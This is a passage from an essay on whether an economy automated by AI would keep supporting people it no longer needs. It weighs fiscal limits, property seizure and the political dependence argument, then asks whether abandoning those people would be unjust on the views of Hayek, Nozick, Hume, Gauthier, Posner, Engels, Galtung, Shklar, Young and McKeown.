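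Their calculation depends on tax revenue keeping pace with output, and governments now raise much of their money by taxing work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* uses a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of national output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly people cut their taxable work in response to a tax. If ε is 1 and capital receives 40% of income, the maximum is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5% of output. If capital receives 90%, the maximum falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. A government would have to tax capital or spending to make up the difference. AI companies might be hard to tax because they can move software ownership to low-tax countries.

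Rising prices could also make the calculation wrong, since the old average income would buy less food if competition from data centres had raised the price of farmland.

Even when support is affordable, somebody has to decide to pay for it. In the tenfold economy, the owners of machines might receive nearly all the income. For a tenth of it to reach everyone else, a legislature has to pass a tax, officials have to collect it, and later governments have to keep it. According to the dependence argument, governments would lose their reasons for doing this, however cheap it became.

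Barnett and colleagues expect governments to keep providing for people. Countries have spent a growing share of their income on social programmes as they became richer, and rich people have not managed to stop them. Barnett and colleagues argue that if the wealthy could dictate policy, they would have abolished progressive income taxes long ago. This is good evidence that the rich do not always get their way, but weaker evidence about an automated economy, because throughout that period governments needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and the growth of social spending might have depended on that need.

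Children benefited when machines reduced the need for their work. Barnett and colleagues describe how farming families once put children to work from about the age of five, until mechanisation made families rich enough to send them to school instead. But these children had parents who loved them and earned wages, and employers would need them when they grew up. Adults whom no employer would ever need again might not be treated as well.

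Qatar is a closer comparison. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, yet citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. Barnett and colleagues expect humanity to live like Qatar's citizens, with machines in place of the migrants. The example shows that a state can support people generously without relying on them for most of its labour. It also shows that doing the work does not entitle anyone to a share, since most of the benefits are closed to migrants. People would be safe in this arrangement only while the state continued to treat them as citizens.

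### Laws that already support people without work

Governments already have ways to share the proceeds of AI. Bruenig (2026), in *AI could destroy the labor market*, argues that "the most boring, well-established social democratic policy approaches" would deal perfectly well with AI's effects on the distribution of income. He separates these from AI's direct effects on things like education and friendship, which are hard to predict and may each need their own remedy. Lost wages, by contrast, are a familiar problem, whether the cause is a machine or old age.

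The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* gives a reason the welfare state might become easier to run. Voters worry that high taxes and generous benefits discourage people from working, which would leave less to share. That worry fades if the economy no longer relies on people's work. A government that now keeps unemployment benefits low so that people look for jobs would have no reason to keep them low once there were no jobs to find.

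Existing programmes are also ready to use. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends strengthening unemployment insurance before building a universal basic income, since nobody knows how large the disruption will be or whom it will affect first. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that when automatic exchanges replaced telephone operators, young people entering the labour market found other occupations, but the operators who lost their jobs suffered. Temporary help such as unemployment insurance suits that kind of loss. If no new occupations appeared, the legislature would have to vote to turn a payment designed for people between jobs into a permanent income.

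Voters may not want direct income support. Bruenig cites a poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic research firm, in which 54% of Americans thought the government should respond to AI-driven unemployment by creating well-paid jobs. Only 17% favoured direct income support, although 49% favoured a special tax on those who profit from AI. Bruenig takes the poll as a sign that Americans are looking for new policies when the old ones would do. But it also suggests that a politician who proposed sending people money might struggle to win an election, even if the government could afford it.

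One solution is to share out the remaining work. In *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok says that less work need not mean unemployment and could mean a shorter week, a longer childhood or an earlier retirement. The headline equates 40% unemployment with a three-day week. The total work is the same in a workforce of 100, since 60 people working five days a week supply 300 days of work, and so do 100 people working three. But the other 40 people would get three days' pay with the shorter week and none if they were unemployed.

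The market has not always shared work in this way. Leontief noted in 1979 that the average working week in American manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, and then hardly moved for more than thirty years. He thought market forces would no longer shorten it, and wanted the government to do so and to top up workers' incomes through taxes and benefits. His proposal, like Bruenig's, relies on a government that answers to voters.

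### Whether owners would keep what they own

Many people in the technology industry fear becoming part of a "permanent underclass", people with no way to move up once AI has taken the jobs that used to make that possible. They hope to protect themselves by buying shares before it is too late. Fernando Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that shares would not protect them.

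Borretti assumes that AI can do all mental and physical work more cheaply than people. Machines then run the economy, and the state enforces property rights. A small group of shareholders owns the companies but does nothing that production or the state requires. Their wealth is only a legal claim on the profits, and the state can cancel it. Borretti expects governments to seize the companies in a serious war, as governments have often seized the property of rich people who had no power to resist. The seizure would not interrupt production, because the same machines would keep running the factories.

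The usual reply is that governments respect property because countries that seize it become poorer. Borretti answers that this holds only while wealth depends on people, who work and invest less when they expect the state to take the results. An obedient AI would produce just as much for a new owner. This is the dependence argument applied to the rich. It also makes Leontief's story of the Iowa farm less reassuring, because the family's gains from its machines depended on the law continuing to recognise its ownership.

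Borretti admits that comparative advantage might leave people useful niches alongside AI, and invites anyone who thinks this likely to make a rigorous case. *On comparative advantage and AGI* describes a tool that Séb Krier of Google DeepMind built to illustrate the principle. The tool shows that people and AI systems can produce more together if people specialise, even when the AI is far better at everything. Krier accepts that this is not enough to ensure that people flourish. Comparative advantage also offers little protection against the state seizing people's shares. A shareholder who could still earn a small wage would be slightly useful to the state, but their shares would be no harder to take.

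Expropriation would not necessarily leave anyone hungry. In the early stages of Borretti's account, the state taxes the machine economy and pays welfare to the unemployed, who spend it on food and rent. A government that seized the companies would have even more money for this. Borretti mainly fears that everyone would end up living at someone else's discretion.

Borretti agrees with Barnett and colleagues that the rich have less political power than most people suppose. Barnett and colleagues welcome this because it means the rich cannot stop a democracy from taxing them to support everyone else. Borretti concludes that they also cannot stop the state from taking everything. Barnett and colleagues expect voters to keep control of the state, but Borretti expects military rivalry to reward governments that hand their decisions to AI, because human leaders need sleep and cannot keep up. He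 expects this to continue until elected officials only approve choices that machines have prepared for them.

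## The view that harm nobody intended is not an injustice

If the darker forecasts came true, and people lost both their wages and their transfers although nobody had wished them harm, some philosophers would call this a terrible misfortune but not an injustice. Friedrich Hayek and Robert Nozick would ask how the loss came about, and might find that nobody had acted unjustly. David Hume and David Gauthier tie justice to mutual benefit, so on their accounts it may not cover people who have nothing to offer others and no way to threaten them.

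### Hayek on results that nobody chose

In *The Mirage of Social Justice*, first published in 1976 as the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek (1982) argued that only human conduct can be just or unjust. He held that a situation can be unjust only if somebody is responsible for "bringing it about or allowing it to come about". A child born with a disability has had bad luck, and calling this unjust makes sense only as a complaint against a creator.

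In a market, each person's income depends on what many other people do, and none of them decides the overall pattern. Hayek concluded that the pattern is neither just nor unjust, and that the phrase "social injustice" is nonsense, like "a moral stone". "There can be no distributive justice where no one distributes," he said in a lecture in Sydney, printed as the Centre for Independent Studies' *Social Justice, Socialism and Democracy* (1976).

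Hayek gives the example of people born in a village where fishing is almost the only way to make a living. He grants that they may be unfortunate, but asks, "Who is supposed to have been unjust?" The same question applies to a factory that closes because its customers switched to a cheaper brand. Hayek accepts that customers can do great harm by taking their business away from people who had counted on it. He still thinks the freedom to do so is essential, and that the law should protect only the expectations its own rules create, such as those based on a contract.

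Ignorance is central to Hayek's argument. In a small group, people can see how their actions affect their neighbours, and custom can require them to help. Someone who buys a shirt in a large society can't know who will gain or lose from the purchase. He thought that strangers could live together only under general rules that were the same for everyone, and that these rules had to require less of people than villagers require of one another.

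Hayek also wrote about groups whose incomes fall through no fault of their own. These losses are signals to leave work that others no longer want, and he thought that even the existing level of wealth depended on such signals. He also argued that fairness requires people to accept undeserved losses, because everyone in a market economy receives benefits they have not morally deserved.

Both arguments are weaker when people can't find other work. A falling wage is a useful signal to a weaver who can become a driver, but not to someone who can't earn a living in any trade. The bargain also looks less fair to people who will bear the market's losses but not share its future gains. Hayek could reply that they had already benefited for years, but this is a better answer to a worker of sixty than to someone just leaving school.

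### Nozick on just steps

The American philosopher Robert Nozick similarly claimed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each choose to pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain gains $250,000, and Nozick asks how anyone could complain, since the fans were entitled to spend their money as they liked.

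Hayek thought it misleading to call a result just if nobody had aimed at it, even when everyone involved had behaved justly. His disagreement with Nozick matters to people who have lost their incomes. If the owners' wealth is just, as Nozick believed, then taxing it to support other people violates the owners' rights. If the distribution is neither just nor unjust, a government can tax the owners without upsetting a just arrangement.

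Nozick's claim also depends on a just starting point. He thought past theft and fraud should be corrected, and he limited what people could come to own. Under his limit, nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like for a drink. A few owners who held all the farmland while everyone else starved might break the same rule, although Nozick expected a working market not to produce such a case.

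### Why Hayek accepted a minimum income

Hayek saw no reason why the government of a free society should not guarantee everyone a minimum income, "a floor below which nobody need to descend". It would go to anyone who "for any reason" could not earn an adequate living in the market, so it would cover workers replaced by machines. He objected to governments deciding what people should earn for their work, but he thought a uniform payment made outside the market did not conflict with freedom or the rule of law.

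Hayek gave two reasons for this guarantee. It might be in everyone's interest as insurance against extreme misfortune, or people might feel a clear moral duty to help those in their community who could not help themselves. In the third volume he went further and called a minimum income a necessary part of a large society, whose members can no longer rely on the small group they were born into.

The insurance argument is strongest when everyone might need the payment. An owner whose wealth looks secure for life has little reason to buy this insurance, and even less if the people who need it can't cause trouble. The moral duty does not depend on the owner's interests, but Hayek limited it to the "organized community" and doubted that many people would give foreigners the same right to an income as their fellow citizens.

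### Plant's reply

Raymond Plant, a British political philosopher and Labour peer, argued that an outcome can be unjust even if nobody intended it, provided people could foresee and avoid it. It's easy to predict that people who start with little property and few marketable skills will, as a group, tend to end up with little, even though nobody can predict how a particular person will do in a market. If others know this and could change it at a reasonable cost, they are responsible for letting it happen.

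Plant also thought that justice concerns both how a harm began and how people respond to it. If a council has rescue boats but leaves families stranded on their roofs in a flood, it may be treating them unjustly even though nobody intended the flood.

Hayek's wording supports Plant's argument. Hayek said that someone can be responsible for a situation by "allowing" it. And when he said that inequality was neither just nor unjust, he meant inequality that was not the "intended or foreseen" result of anyone's action.

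Hayek's best answer is that a government can foresee that some people will lose without knowing who they will be or what each of them ought to have instead. He asked what a nurse should earn compared with a butcher, or a coal miner compared with a judge, and thought that "social justice" did not help to decide. If the state fixed these incomes anyway, pay would no longer show people where their work was wanted, and officials would have to tell them where to work. An outcome may therefore be avoidable only by unjust means. Hayek held that no one has a duty to bring something about unless there is a just way to do it, and that a government's duties of justice extend only as far as it can affect people's positions through uniform rules.

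This argument is a strong answer to a welder who demands the old wage forever, but a poor one to someone who is starving. A government can help people who are starving without predicting who will lose their income or deciding what each job is worth. It can wait until people have too little to live on and then pay them all the same amount, which Hayek considered compatible with freedom.

Hayek also worried that a general rule imposing a duty to help can't easily specify who must help. He believed that English common law recognised only one such duty between strangers, to assist people in danger at sea. A tax solves this problem by giving everyone a defined share of the cost. A government that lets people starve when a uniform payment would save them is therefore making a choice, and Hayek agreed that a government's conduct can be unjust. So he could no longer say that nobody was to blame,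 though he could still say that the duty to pay is a matter of humanity rather than justice.

### Hume's powerless creatures

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that rules of justice, especially rules about property, exist because they are useful to the people who follow them. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice, strictly speaking, and that they could own nothing except what we allowed them to keep.

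Gentle treatment might include food and shelter, so Hume's view does not permit cruelty. But the creatures would have no right to their food, and masters who took it back would be guilty of unkindness, not theft.

Hume's test for whether creatures are owed justice is whether they can resist, not whether they are useful. People no employer wanted would still pass it if they could riot or bring down a government. They would fail only if they lost that power too, which Drago and Laine fear would happen once states had cheap autonomous weapons.

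### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier based a complete moral theory on mutual benefit. His theory belongs to a tradition in which moral rules get their force from an agreement that self-interested people would make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* traces this tradition to Thomas Hobbes.

Gauthier begins with people who take no interest in how well others do. They will accept a moral rule only if they expect to do better with it than without it. Rules against cheating pass this test because people who can trust one another produce more together than they do separately.

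They then have to divide the gain. Gauthier measures how much each person concedes as a fraction:

(best possible deal − actual deal) / (best possible deal − result with no deal)

The fairest bargain is the one that makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible. Suppose a landowner working alone would produce 60 sacks of grain and a labourer working alone 20, but together they would produce 120. Cooperation gains them 40 sacks. Neither would accept less than they could produce alone, so the landowner could get at most 100 sacks and the labourer at most 60. If they share the gain equally, the landowner gets 80 and the labourer gets 40. Each has then conceded half of what they might have gained, and any other division would make one of them concede more than half.

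Now suppose the landowner buys machines and can produce 200 sacks alone. The labourer can still produce 20 alone, and together they would produce 220, the same as they would separately. Cooperation no longer produces a gain, so the landowner has no reason to accept any rule for the labourer's benefit. Gauthier revised his theory in 2013 to compare each person's actual gain with their potential gain, but this does not help a labourer whose potential gain is zero.

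Gauthier also required that nobody enter the bargain from a position they had reached by making others worse off, which seems to forbid the landowner from seizing the labourer's 20 sacks. He wanted this restriction because people are unlikely to keep an agreement that began with coercion. That reason doesn't apply to a landowner who needs no agreement with the labourer. If the labourer can't fight back either, the theory gives the landowner no reason not to seize the sacks.

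Gauthier accepted that his theory excluded animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth, who were, in his words, "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He treated the elderly differently because they had earned their support through earlier work. Replaced workers could say the same, but the landowner gains nothing now from work they did years ago. Supporting them would be in the landowner's interest only if abandoning them would lose the trust of people whose cooperation still mattered.

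Gauthier's theory would excuse much more than Hayek's. Hayek's rules protect strangers and foreigners whether or not they are useful, so stealing from a helpless person is always unjust. On Gauthier's account, no harm to someone outside the bargain is unjust, even if it is intended. The strong would do the weak no injustice by robbing them, let alone by forgetting about them. If the dependence argument is right, the theory implies that institutions would do no injustice to the people they abandon.

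### Bringing people back into the bargain

Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that we owe certain duties to everyone, however little power or ability they have. Others have tried to show that self-interested people would include more of those who seem to have nothing to offer.

Lawrence Becker (2005) pointed out that many disabled people already contribute, and that others could with suitable equipment or rehabilitation. Everyone gains when another person becomes able to contribute, so this help can be worth paying for. The same reasoning would support retraining workers, as long as the training costs less than their later work is worth. It gives no reason to help people whose work would be worth almost nothing after any amount of training.

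Becker proposed social insurance for people who can't be rehabilitated. Anyone might become disabled later, so everyone could have a reason to join a scheme that offered decent care to whoever needed it. But healthy people know they are less likely to claim than people who are already disabled, so they have no self-interested reason to pay equal premiums. Insurance against losing work to machines would face the same problem. People might agree to it while most of them still feared for their own jobs, but the owners of the machines would have little reason to join once the jobs were gone.

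Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis (2005) argued that the main purpose of a contract is to build trust, which makes agreements easier to enforce. People who rely on others for care can contribute by setting aside the fear of neglect and trusting their carers, so contribution includes much more than paid work. But this contribution protects them only if the powerful benefit from the trust it creates, and an owner who deals mainly with machines might not. Silvers and Francis also assume that people who have learned to cooperate lose the urge to cheat. If that is true, good treatment could outlast the need that produced it, but critics often question the assumption.

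Someone could also gain protection through another person's affection. Andrew Cohen imagines that Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko. If Jane agreed and then hurt Rosko, she would wrong the dog as well as Bob. A grandfather who no longer contributed anything could gain standing in the same way, but only if his family insisted on it and had bargaining power.

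### Posner's wealth maximisation

Richard Posner reached a similar conclusion through willingness to pay. In a 1979 article, revised for a 1981 book, he set out wealth maximisation as a moral principle. In both versions he considered a person born with a severe mental disability whose "net social product is negative". If such a person needs £30,000 of support a year and can do £5,000 worth of work, the net product is minus £25,000. Hammond quotes Posner's conclusion that this person "would have no right to the means of support", even though he is not to blame for being unable to support himself.

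Posner admitted that this "grates on modern sensibilities" but saw no way to avoid it that was consistent with any major ethical system. In the 1979 article he argued that giving an inventor and a person with a severe mental disability the same claim on resources ignored the differences between people, and that redistribution reduced the freedom of those who paid for it. Hammond replied that utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total wellbeing, is surely more sensitive to such a person's needs. So are theories that ask what people would choose if they did not know what abilities they would have. Posner rejected that approach partly because it "opens the door to the claims of the nonproductive". This objection assumes that unproductive people have no claims, which is the point in dispute.

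Posner did allow some redistribution. He thought a modest amount might pay for itself by reducing crime, and that a government might need to organise help for the poor because people who cared about poverty would otherwise each leave the giving to others. The first reason depends on what the poor might do to other people, and the second on how other people feel about them.

Posner's example is a person disabled from birth, but his reasoning rests on earning power, so it would apply equally to a healthy welder whose skills had become worthless. This is odd, because Posner also argued that productive people give society more than they receive in pay. The welder would have spent decades leaving everyone else better off, but that would not count once the welder consumed more than they produced.

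*Posner's Wealth Maximization for Welfare Maximization* (Ng, 2016) reports that by the mid-1980s Posner had stopped treating the principle as the only standard and called it "an incomplete guide". In the 1990s he listed the abolition of all welfare programmes among the implications of a strictly economic approach to law, alongside torture and contracts of self-enslavement.

Ng complains that Posner, in his later pragmatism, does not explain how to weigh wealth against other considerations. Ng wants judges to give a pound the same weight whoever holds it, and the legislature to reduce inequality through general taxes and transfers. Judges would then use wealth maximisation to decide particular cases, and a person whose product was negative could still receive support.

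## The view that an economy's neglect can be an injustice

Hayek held that a market's results could not be unjust because nobody had chosen them. Other writers agree that nobody chose them but still call some unjust, usually because people knew about the harm and could have prevented it. These writers disagree about who is responsible and whether anyone deserves blame.

### Engels on social murder

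In *Condition of the Working Class in England*, the German socialist Friedrich Engels (1845) accused English society of "social murder". By "society" he meant the ruling class, which in England was the bourgeoisie, the owners of property and businesses.

Engels thought the deaths of poor workers were murder. If one person injures another and the victim dies, we call it manslaughter, and if the attacker knew the injury would be fatal, we call it murder. In his view, the ruling class put workers in conditions that were bound to kill them early, used the law to keep them there, and let the conditions continue knowing that thousands would die. He admitted that the offence was "more one of omission than of commission", and that the deaths looked natural because "no man sees the murderer".

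Engels's charge of murder depended on society knowing the harm it caused, so he tried to prove that knowledge from official reports. One put the average lifespan in Liverpool in 1840 at 35 years for the gentry and professional men and 15 for labourers, though the deaths of small children pulled such averages down. In Manchester, more than 57% of working-class children died before the age of five, compared with 20% in the higher classes. P. H. Holland, a doctor who investigated a Manchester suburb for the government, found that deaths in bad streets fell by a quarter after improvements. His finding is especially important to the accusation because it suggests that many of the deaths were preventable.

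The charge also requires a duty to prevent them. Engels wrote in a footnote that the ruling class had a duty to protect everyone's life and see that no one starved, but he thought his German readers needed no proof of this. Posner denied that there was such a duty to people who could not support themselves. Someone who shared his view could accept every figure and still reject the charge.

Engels called the murder "malicious", but the reports he relied on show that the ruling class could foresee the deaths, not that anyone intended them. His complaint that the bourgeoisie read about dying children in the newspapers "and takes no further trouble in the matter" describes indifference.

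He also noticed that wage workers were in one respect less secure than slaves. A master had a selfish reason to keep a slave alive, while a mill owner could dismiss a worker in a slump and hire another when trade recovered. Mill owners needed workers as a group, but this did not protect any particular worker from starving.

### Galtung's structural violence

In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969), the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung wrote that violence is present when something influences people so that their physical and mental lives fall short of what they could be. He rejected the narrower view that violence requires someone who intends to injure or kill, because a world without such deliberate harm could still contain a great deal that a believer in peace ought to oppose.

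Galtung counts the gap between what is and what could be as violence only if it is avoidable. A death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century would be hard to call violence, since it might have been unavoidable, but the same death today is violence because the world has the medicine to prevent it. A famine such as Bengal's in 1943 would also count as violence if food could have reached the people who died.

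Galtung used the term "structural violence" for harm that nobody can trace to a particular person. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?*, quotes his remark that it "shows up as unequal power and consequently as unequal life chances".

On this definition, more deaths count as violence as an economy grows richer. In an economy with ten times today's output, a death from hunger would be easy to prevent, so it would clearly count.

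Critics object that the definition covers too much. Bufacchi says he has never met anyone who has fulfilled their potential, and that if every such failure is an injustice, "we might as well just give up". A gifted pianist whose parents could not afford lessons would count as a victim of violence, as would a child who starved. Galtung's defenders could limit the definition to what people need to stay alive. That would cover the most severe abandonment but exclude a worker who takes a duller job after a factory closes. Even the narrower definition would not establish who is responsible for meeting those needs.

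### Shklar on misfortune and passive injustice

People often call a disaster a misfortune if it has a natural cause and an injustice if someone is to blame. The American political theorist Judith Shklar argued in *The Faces of Injustice* (1990) that no fixed rule can separate the two. No one causes an earthquake, but officials may have ignored warnings about unsafe buildings, and may leave the survivors without shelter. Shklar called the refusal to prevent harm, or to reduce the damage afterwards, "passive injustice". She expected ordinary citizens, as well as public servants, to do more.

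Where people draw the line also depends on their part in the harm. According to City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, an account of the book, people who cause suffering or do nothing to stop it tend to regard it as unavoidable. A company that automates its call centre may say that technology eliminated the jobs, while a dismissed operator may point out that managers chose the date and the size of the redundancy payment. Shklar therefore wanted political decisions to give the victim's voice its full weight. This can't settle every case, since a family may blame the council for a flood that no wall could have held back.

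If Hayek asked who had been unjust to the unlucky people in his fishing village, Shklar would name anyone who could have helped but refused. That could include almost everyone, and it doesn't settle how much each person has to do.

### Sandy's search for a home

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young tried to explain how millions of people can share responsibility for an injustice that none of them caused alone. Her main book on the subject, *Responsibility for Justice*, was unfinished when she died in 2006 and was published in 2011. Her central example is a woman called Sandy, whose story she told in detail in a University of Kansas lecture published as Young (2003), *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*.

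Sandy is a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. A developer buys her run-down apartment building in the city to turn it into condominiums. She already spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for somewhere closer to work, but the few apartments near the mall are too expensive. Most of the suburban apartments she can afford are on the far side of the city, so she uses her savings as a down payment on a car. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years.

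After two months she finds a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive from her job. The children will share the bedroom, and she will sleep in the living room. The landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, as most landlords do, but she has spent her savings on the car and now faces homelessness.

Sandy has done nothing wrong, and no one in the story has clearly wronged her. The agent who helped her search went out of his way to arrange viewings. Her old landlord had a legal right to sell the building, and nobody expects landlords to refuse to sell. Well-paid young professionals wanted to live in the city centre, which gave developers a reason to convert buildings like hers. Many people who contribute to the shortage of cheap housing would be sorry to hear about her.

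Young called this harm a structural injustice, meaning a harm that comes from social processes in which many people take part, most of them following accepted rules. She denied that it was bad luck, like being struck by lightning, because a city with a healthy market economy and little non-profit housing will predictably have too few decent homes that poorer people can afford.

### Responsibility without blame

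Young thinks blame is the wrong response to this kind of injustice. A court looks for a person whose action departed from normal behaviour and caused the harm. Nobody can trace Sandy's eviction to a particular condominium buyer, and normal behaviour produced the shortage.

Young proposed "political responsibility" instead. People have it because their actions contribute to the process that harms others, and they meet it by working together to change that process. A renter might campaign for public housing, and a bank manager might press the bank to finance cheaper homes. Young gave people considerable freedom in how to act, but she did not regard acting as optional charity. The victims share the responsibility because they have the most to gain from change and often understand the problem best.

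She reserved blame for specific wrongs, such as banks refusing to lend in certain neighbourhoods or landlords letting their buildings decay. But she thought blaming people for a general housing shortage would make them defensive and divide those who needed to work together.

Since most people take part in many unjust processes, Young suggested that they decide where to put their effort by considering how they are connected to the harm, how much power they have to change it, how much they benefit from it, and how strong an interest they have in changing it. For example, a housing official has more power than a well-off tenant, but the tenant can give up some advantages without serious hardship. According to *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, in her finished theory people should also consider what they are able to do collectively.

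In Young's theory, people with nothing to offer still have a claim on everyone whose actions help to produce their hardship, whereas in Gauthier's bargain they lose their claim when others can no longer gain from cooperating with them. On Young's view, if data centres bid up the price of farmland until some families could not buy food, the centres' owners and customers would share responsibility for those families, even if nobody needed the families' labour any more.

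The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman replied that Sandy may have suffered a misfortune, and that others might owe her only the help they owe any innocent person in trouble. Browne (2024) defends Young in *The Untraceability of Structural Injustice*, answering that Sandy's neighbours are not mere bystanders because they take part in the housing market that puts her at risk. This answer is weaker when applied to someone who lives far away and has nothing to do with that market. That person would still have the duty to help that Reiman describes, but might not have the responsibility that Young describes.

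### Nussbaum's objection

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, objected that Young let people off for past failures to act. Nussbaum argued that if a woman has a responsibility to act and does nothing, then once the time to act has passed she is "guilty of not having shouldered her responsibility". Without guilt for past inaction, a housing minister could ignore a shortage for ten years and still bear only a responsibility to act in the future.

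Browne replies with the example of Rosa, who rents in the London suburbs because she has to commute to a job in the centre. By renting there, she adds very slightly to the demand that prices other people out. If Rosa is guilty because she has not campaigned for affordable housing, she must also be guilty over every other structural injustice to which she contributes, and there may be thousands. Browne therefore takes up a suggestion Reiman made in passing and treats responsibility in Young's sense as something like an imperfect duty, which requires people to do something but lets them choose when and how.

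This reply excuses Rosa, who could not work on everything. It is a much weaker excuse for the minister, whose job is housing. Even Rosa might fail an imperfect duty if she went through life without doing anything about any injustice. So Nussbaum's objection still applies, mainly to people with power.

Andrea Sangiovanni offers a different reason for blaming people who contribute very little to a harm. He imagines a man wired to a torture machine with fifty million switches, each of which also turns on the lights in somebody's house. The man can't feel the effect of any single switch, but all of them together cause severe pain. The householders can avoid hurting him only by organising to rewire the network. Sangiovanni argues that if people know roughly what their actions do and have reasonable alternatives, they treat the victim as an inferior by being indifferent.

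Browne accepts that the householders are liable, because the harm can be traced to them through the wires. But she thinks most people who contribute to a housing shortage differ from them, because nobody can trace Sandy's hardship to any one of these people and they cannot simply opt out of ordinary life. Sangiovanni and Browne therefore disagree about whether ordinary participants in a housing market are like the householders.

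### Pure, avoidable and deliberate

The political theorist Maeve McKeown thinks Young underestimated how much some people could do for Sandy. In *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice* (2024), she divides structural injustice into three kinds. It is pure if nobody intends or could foresee it, and nobody can remedy it without changing the whole social structure. It is avoidable if it is foreseeable and some people could remedy it but fail to. It is deliberate if powerful people could remedy it but intentionally keep it going because they benefit.

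McKeown classes Sandy's case as an avoidable injustice. In American housing courts, 90% of landlords have a lawyer, compared with 10% of tenants. McKeown cites the sociologist Matthew Desmond's account of a South Bronx programme that gave families legal aid between 2005 and 2008 and prevented eviction in 86% of cases. Landlords could also charge less, and governments could pay part of poor families' rent. McKeown's example of deliberate injustice is sweatshop labour, which clothing multinationals help to preserve by lobbying and by writing weak standards for themselves. McKeown doubts that any case is pure, though climate change might be. McKeown holds that people who could remedy an injustice and fail to do so are morally responsible for it, not just politically responsible as Young thought.

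An economy that dropped people it no longer needed would rarely fit the deliberate kind of injustice. In McKeown's examples, the powerful keep others vulnerable in order to exploit them, as landlords do for rent and clothing companies do for cheap labour. Marx's reserve army of the unemployed fits this pattern because it holds down wages. But an owner whose machines do everything gains nothing from the poverty of people nobody would hire. If that owner lobbied against a tax to support them, the aim would probably be to keep the money, and it would be met just as well if those people all became rich some other way.

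Bufacchi complains that McKeown relies on intention without analysing it. He points to the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between what people intend and what they do intentionally. On this view, the lobbying owner does not intend people's poverty but impoverishes them intentionally, because the owner knows what will happen and goes ahead. Whether the case counts as "deliberate" depends on which of these McKeown means. Bufacchi also worries that by relying on what particular people intend, the theory returns to the personal injustice that theorists of structural injustice wanted to get beyond.

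The avoidable kind of injustice fits much better, at least while a government could tax the machines and pay everyone an income. Economists have warned about lost wages for decades, so legislators could hardly call the problem unforeseen. If they had the money and power to act, their failure would meet McKeown's definition even if they wished the unemployed well.

The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe is harder to classify. In the worst version, people see the harm coming, but competition leaves nobody able to stop it. It isn't pure injustice by McKeown's formal definition, because it is foreseeable, and it isn't avoidable injustice either, because nobody can remedy it. McKeown also describes pure injustice more loosely, as the unintended result of a process that everyone finds very hard to stay out of. That description would fit, and nobody would be to blame. The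 classification therefore depends on whether anyone could act to stop the harm.

### Whether "the system" hides people who choose

Blaming an indifferent system may excuse people who could act. *To make live or let die?*, by the anthropologist Tania Li (2010), examines this problem in rural Asia. Large numbers of people there have lost the land they lived on, and governments have cut programmes that once supported them. New factory jobs have not replaced their lost livelihoods, so Li considers them surplus to the needs of capital rather than a plausible reserve of labour. Li asks, "Who, then, would act to keep these people alive, and why would they act?"

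In its 2008 report on agriculture, the World Bank expected that people who left farms would eventually find work in cities. Li, in *Surplus Populations*, objects that this may never happen in some places. New factories in China don't help highlanders pushed off their land on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. In the 2010 article, Li also asks why governments would decide not to intervene when they could, or would support one group while abandoning another. Li thus treats letting people die as a choice officials can make.

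The geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore calls this kind of policy "organized abandonment". The interview *Organized Abandonment w/ Ruth Wilson Gilmore* (Death Panel, 2022) introduces it as a capacity of the capitalist state. New Books Network's *Abolition Geography* summarises her argument that an "anti-state state", whose leaders win power by promising to shrink government, responds to crises by abandoning people and places it considers surplus.

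The word "organized" emphasizes that abandonment takes work. A legislature has to vote to end a benefit, and officials have to stop the payments. People also have to carry out evictions. Desmond, whom McKeown quotes, points out that the American government defends landlords' right to charge what they like, sends armed officers to remove families, and publishes eviction records that landlords can use. Sandy's landlord acted within the law, but legislators wrote that law and could change it.

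Attempts to change a structure can also reveal who supports it. According to GSDRC's summary of his article *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, Galtung expected those who benefit from structural violence to defend the existing order when something threatened it. For example, a housing shortage may seem to be nobody's doing until a city proposes to cap rents and a landlords' association pays for a campaign against the cap.

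Defenders of these decision-makers reply that competition leaves them little choice. A factory owner who keeps the workers on when a foreign rival is much cheaper may go bankrupt, and the workers would then lose their jobs anyway. McKeown accepts that business owners can experience the pursuit of profit as a law they must obey. Haslanger, in *Agency under Structural Constraints in Social Systems*, argues that unjust structures can last without anyone being unusually selfish, because people depend on established practices to work with others and because physical things like buildings are costly to change.

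McKeown answers that a structure makes some choices harder but not impossible, and that powerful people have more "elbow room". A landlord with a hundred apartments could get by on lower rents, while Sandy can't risk a reputation as a difficult tenant.

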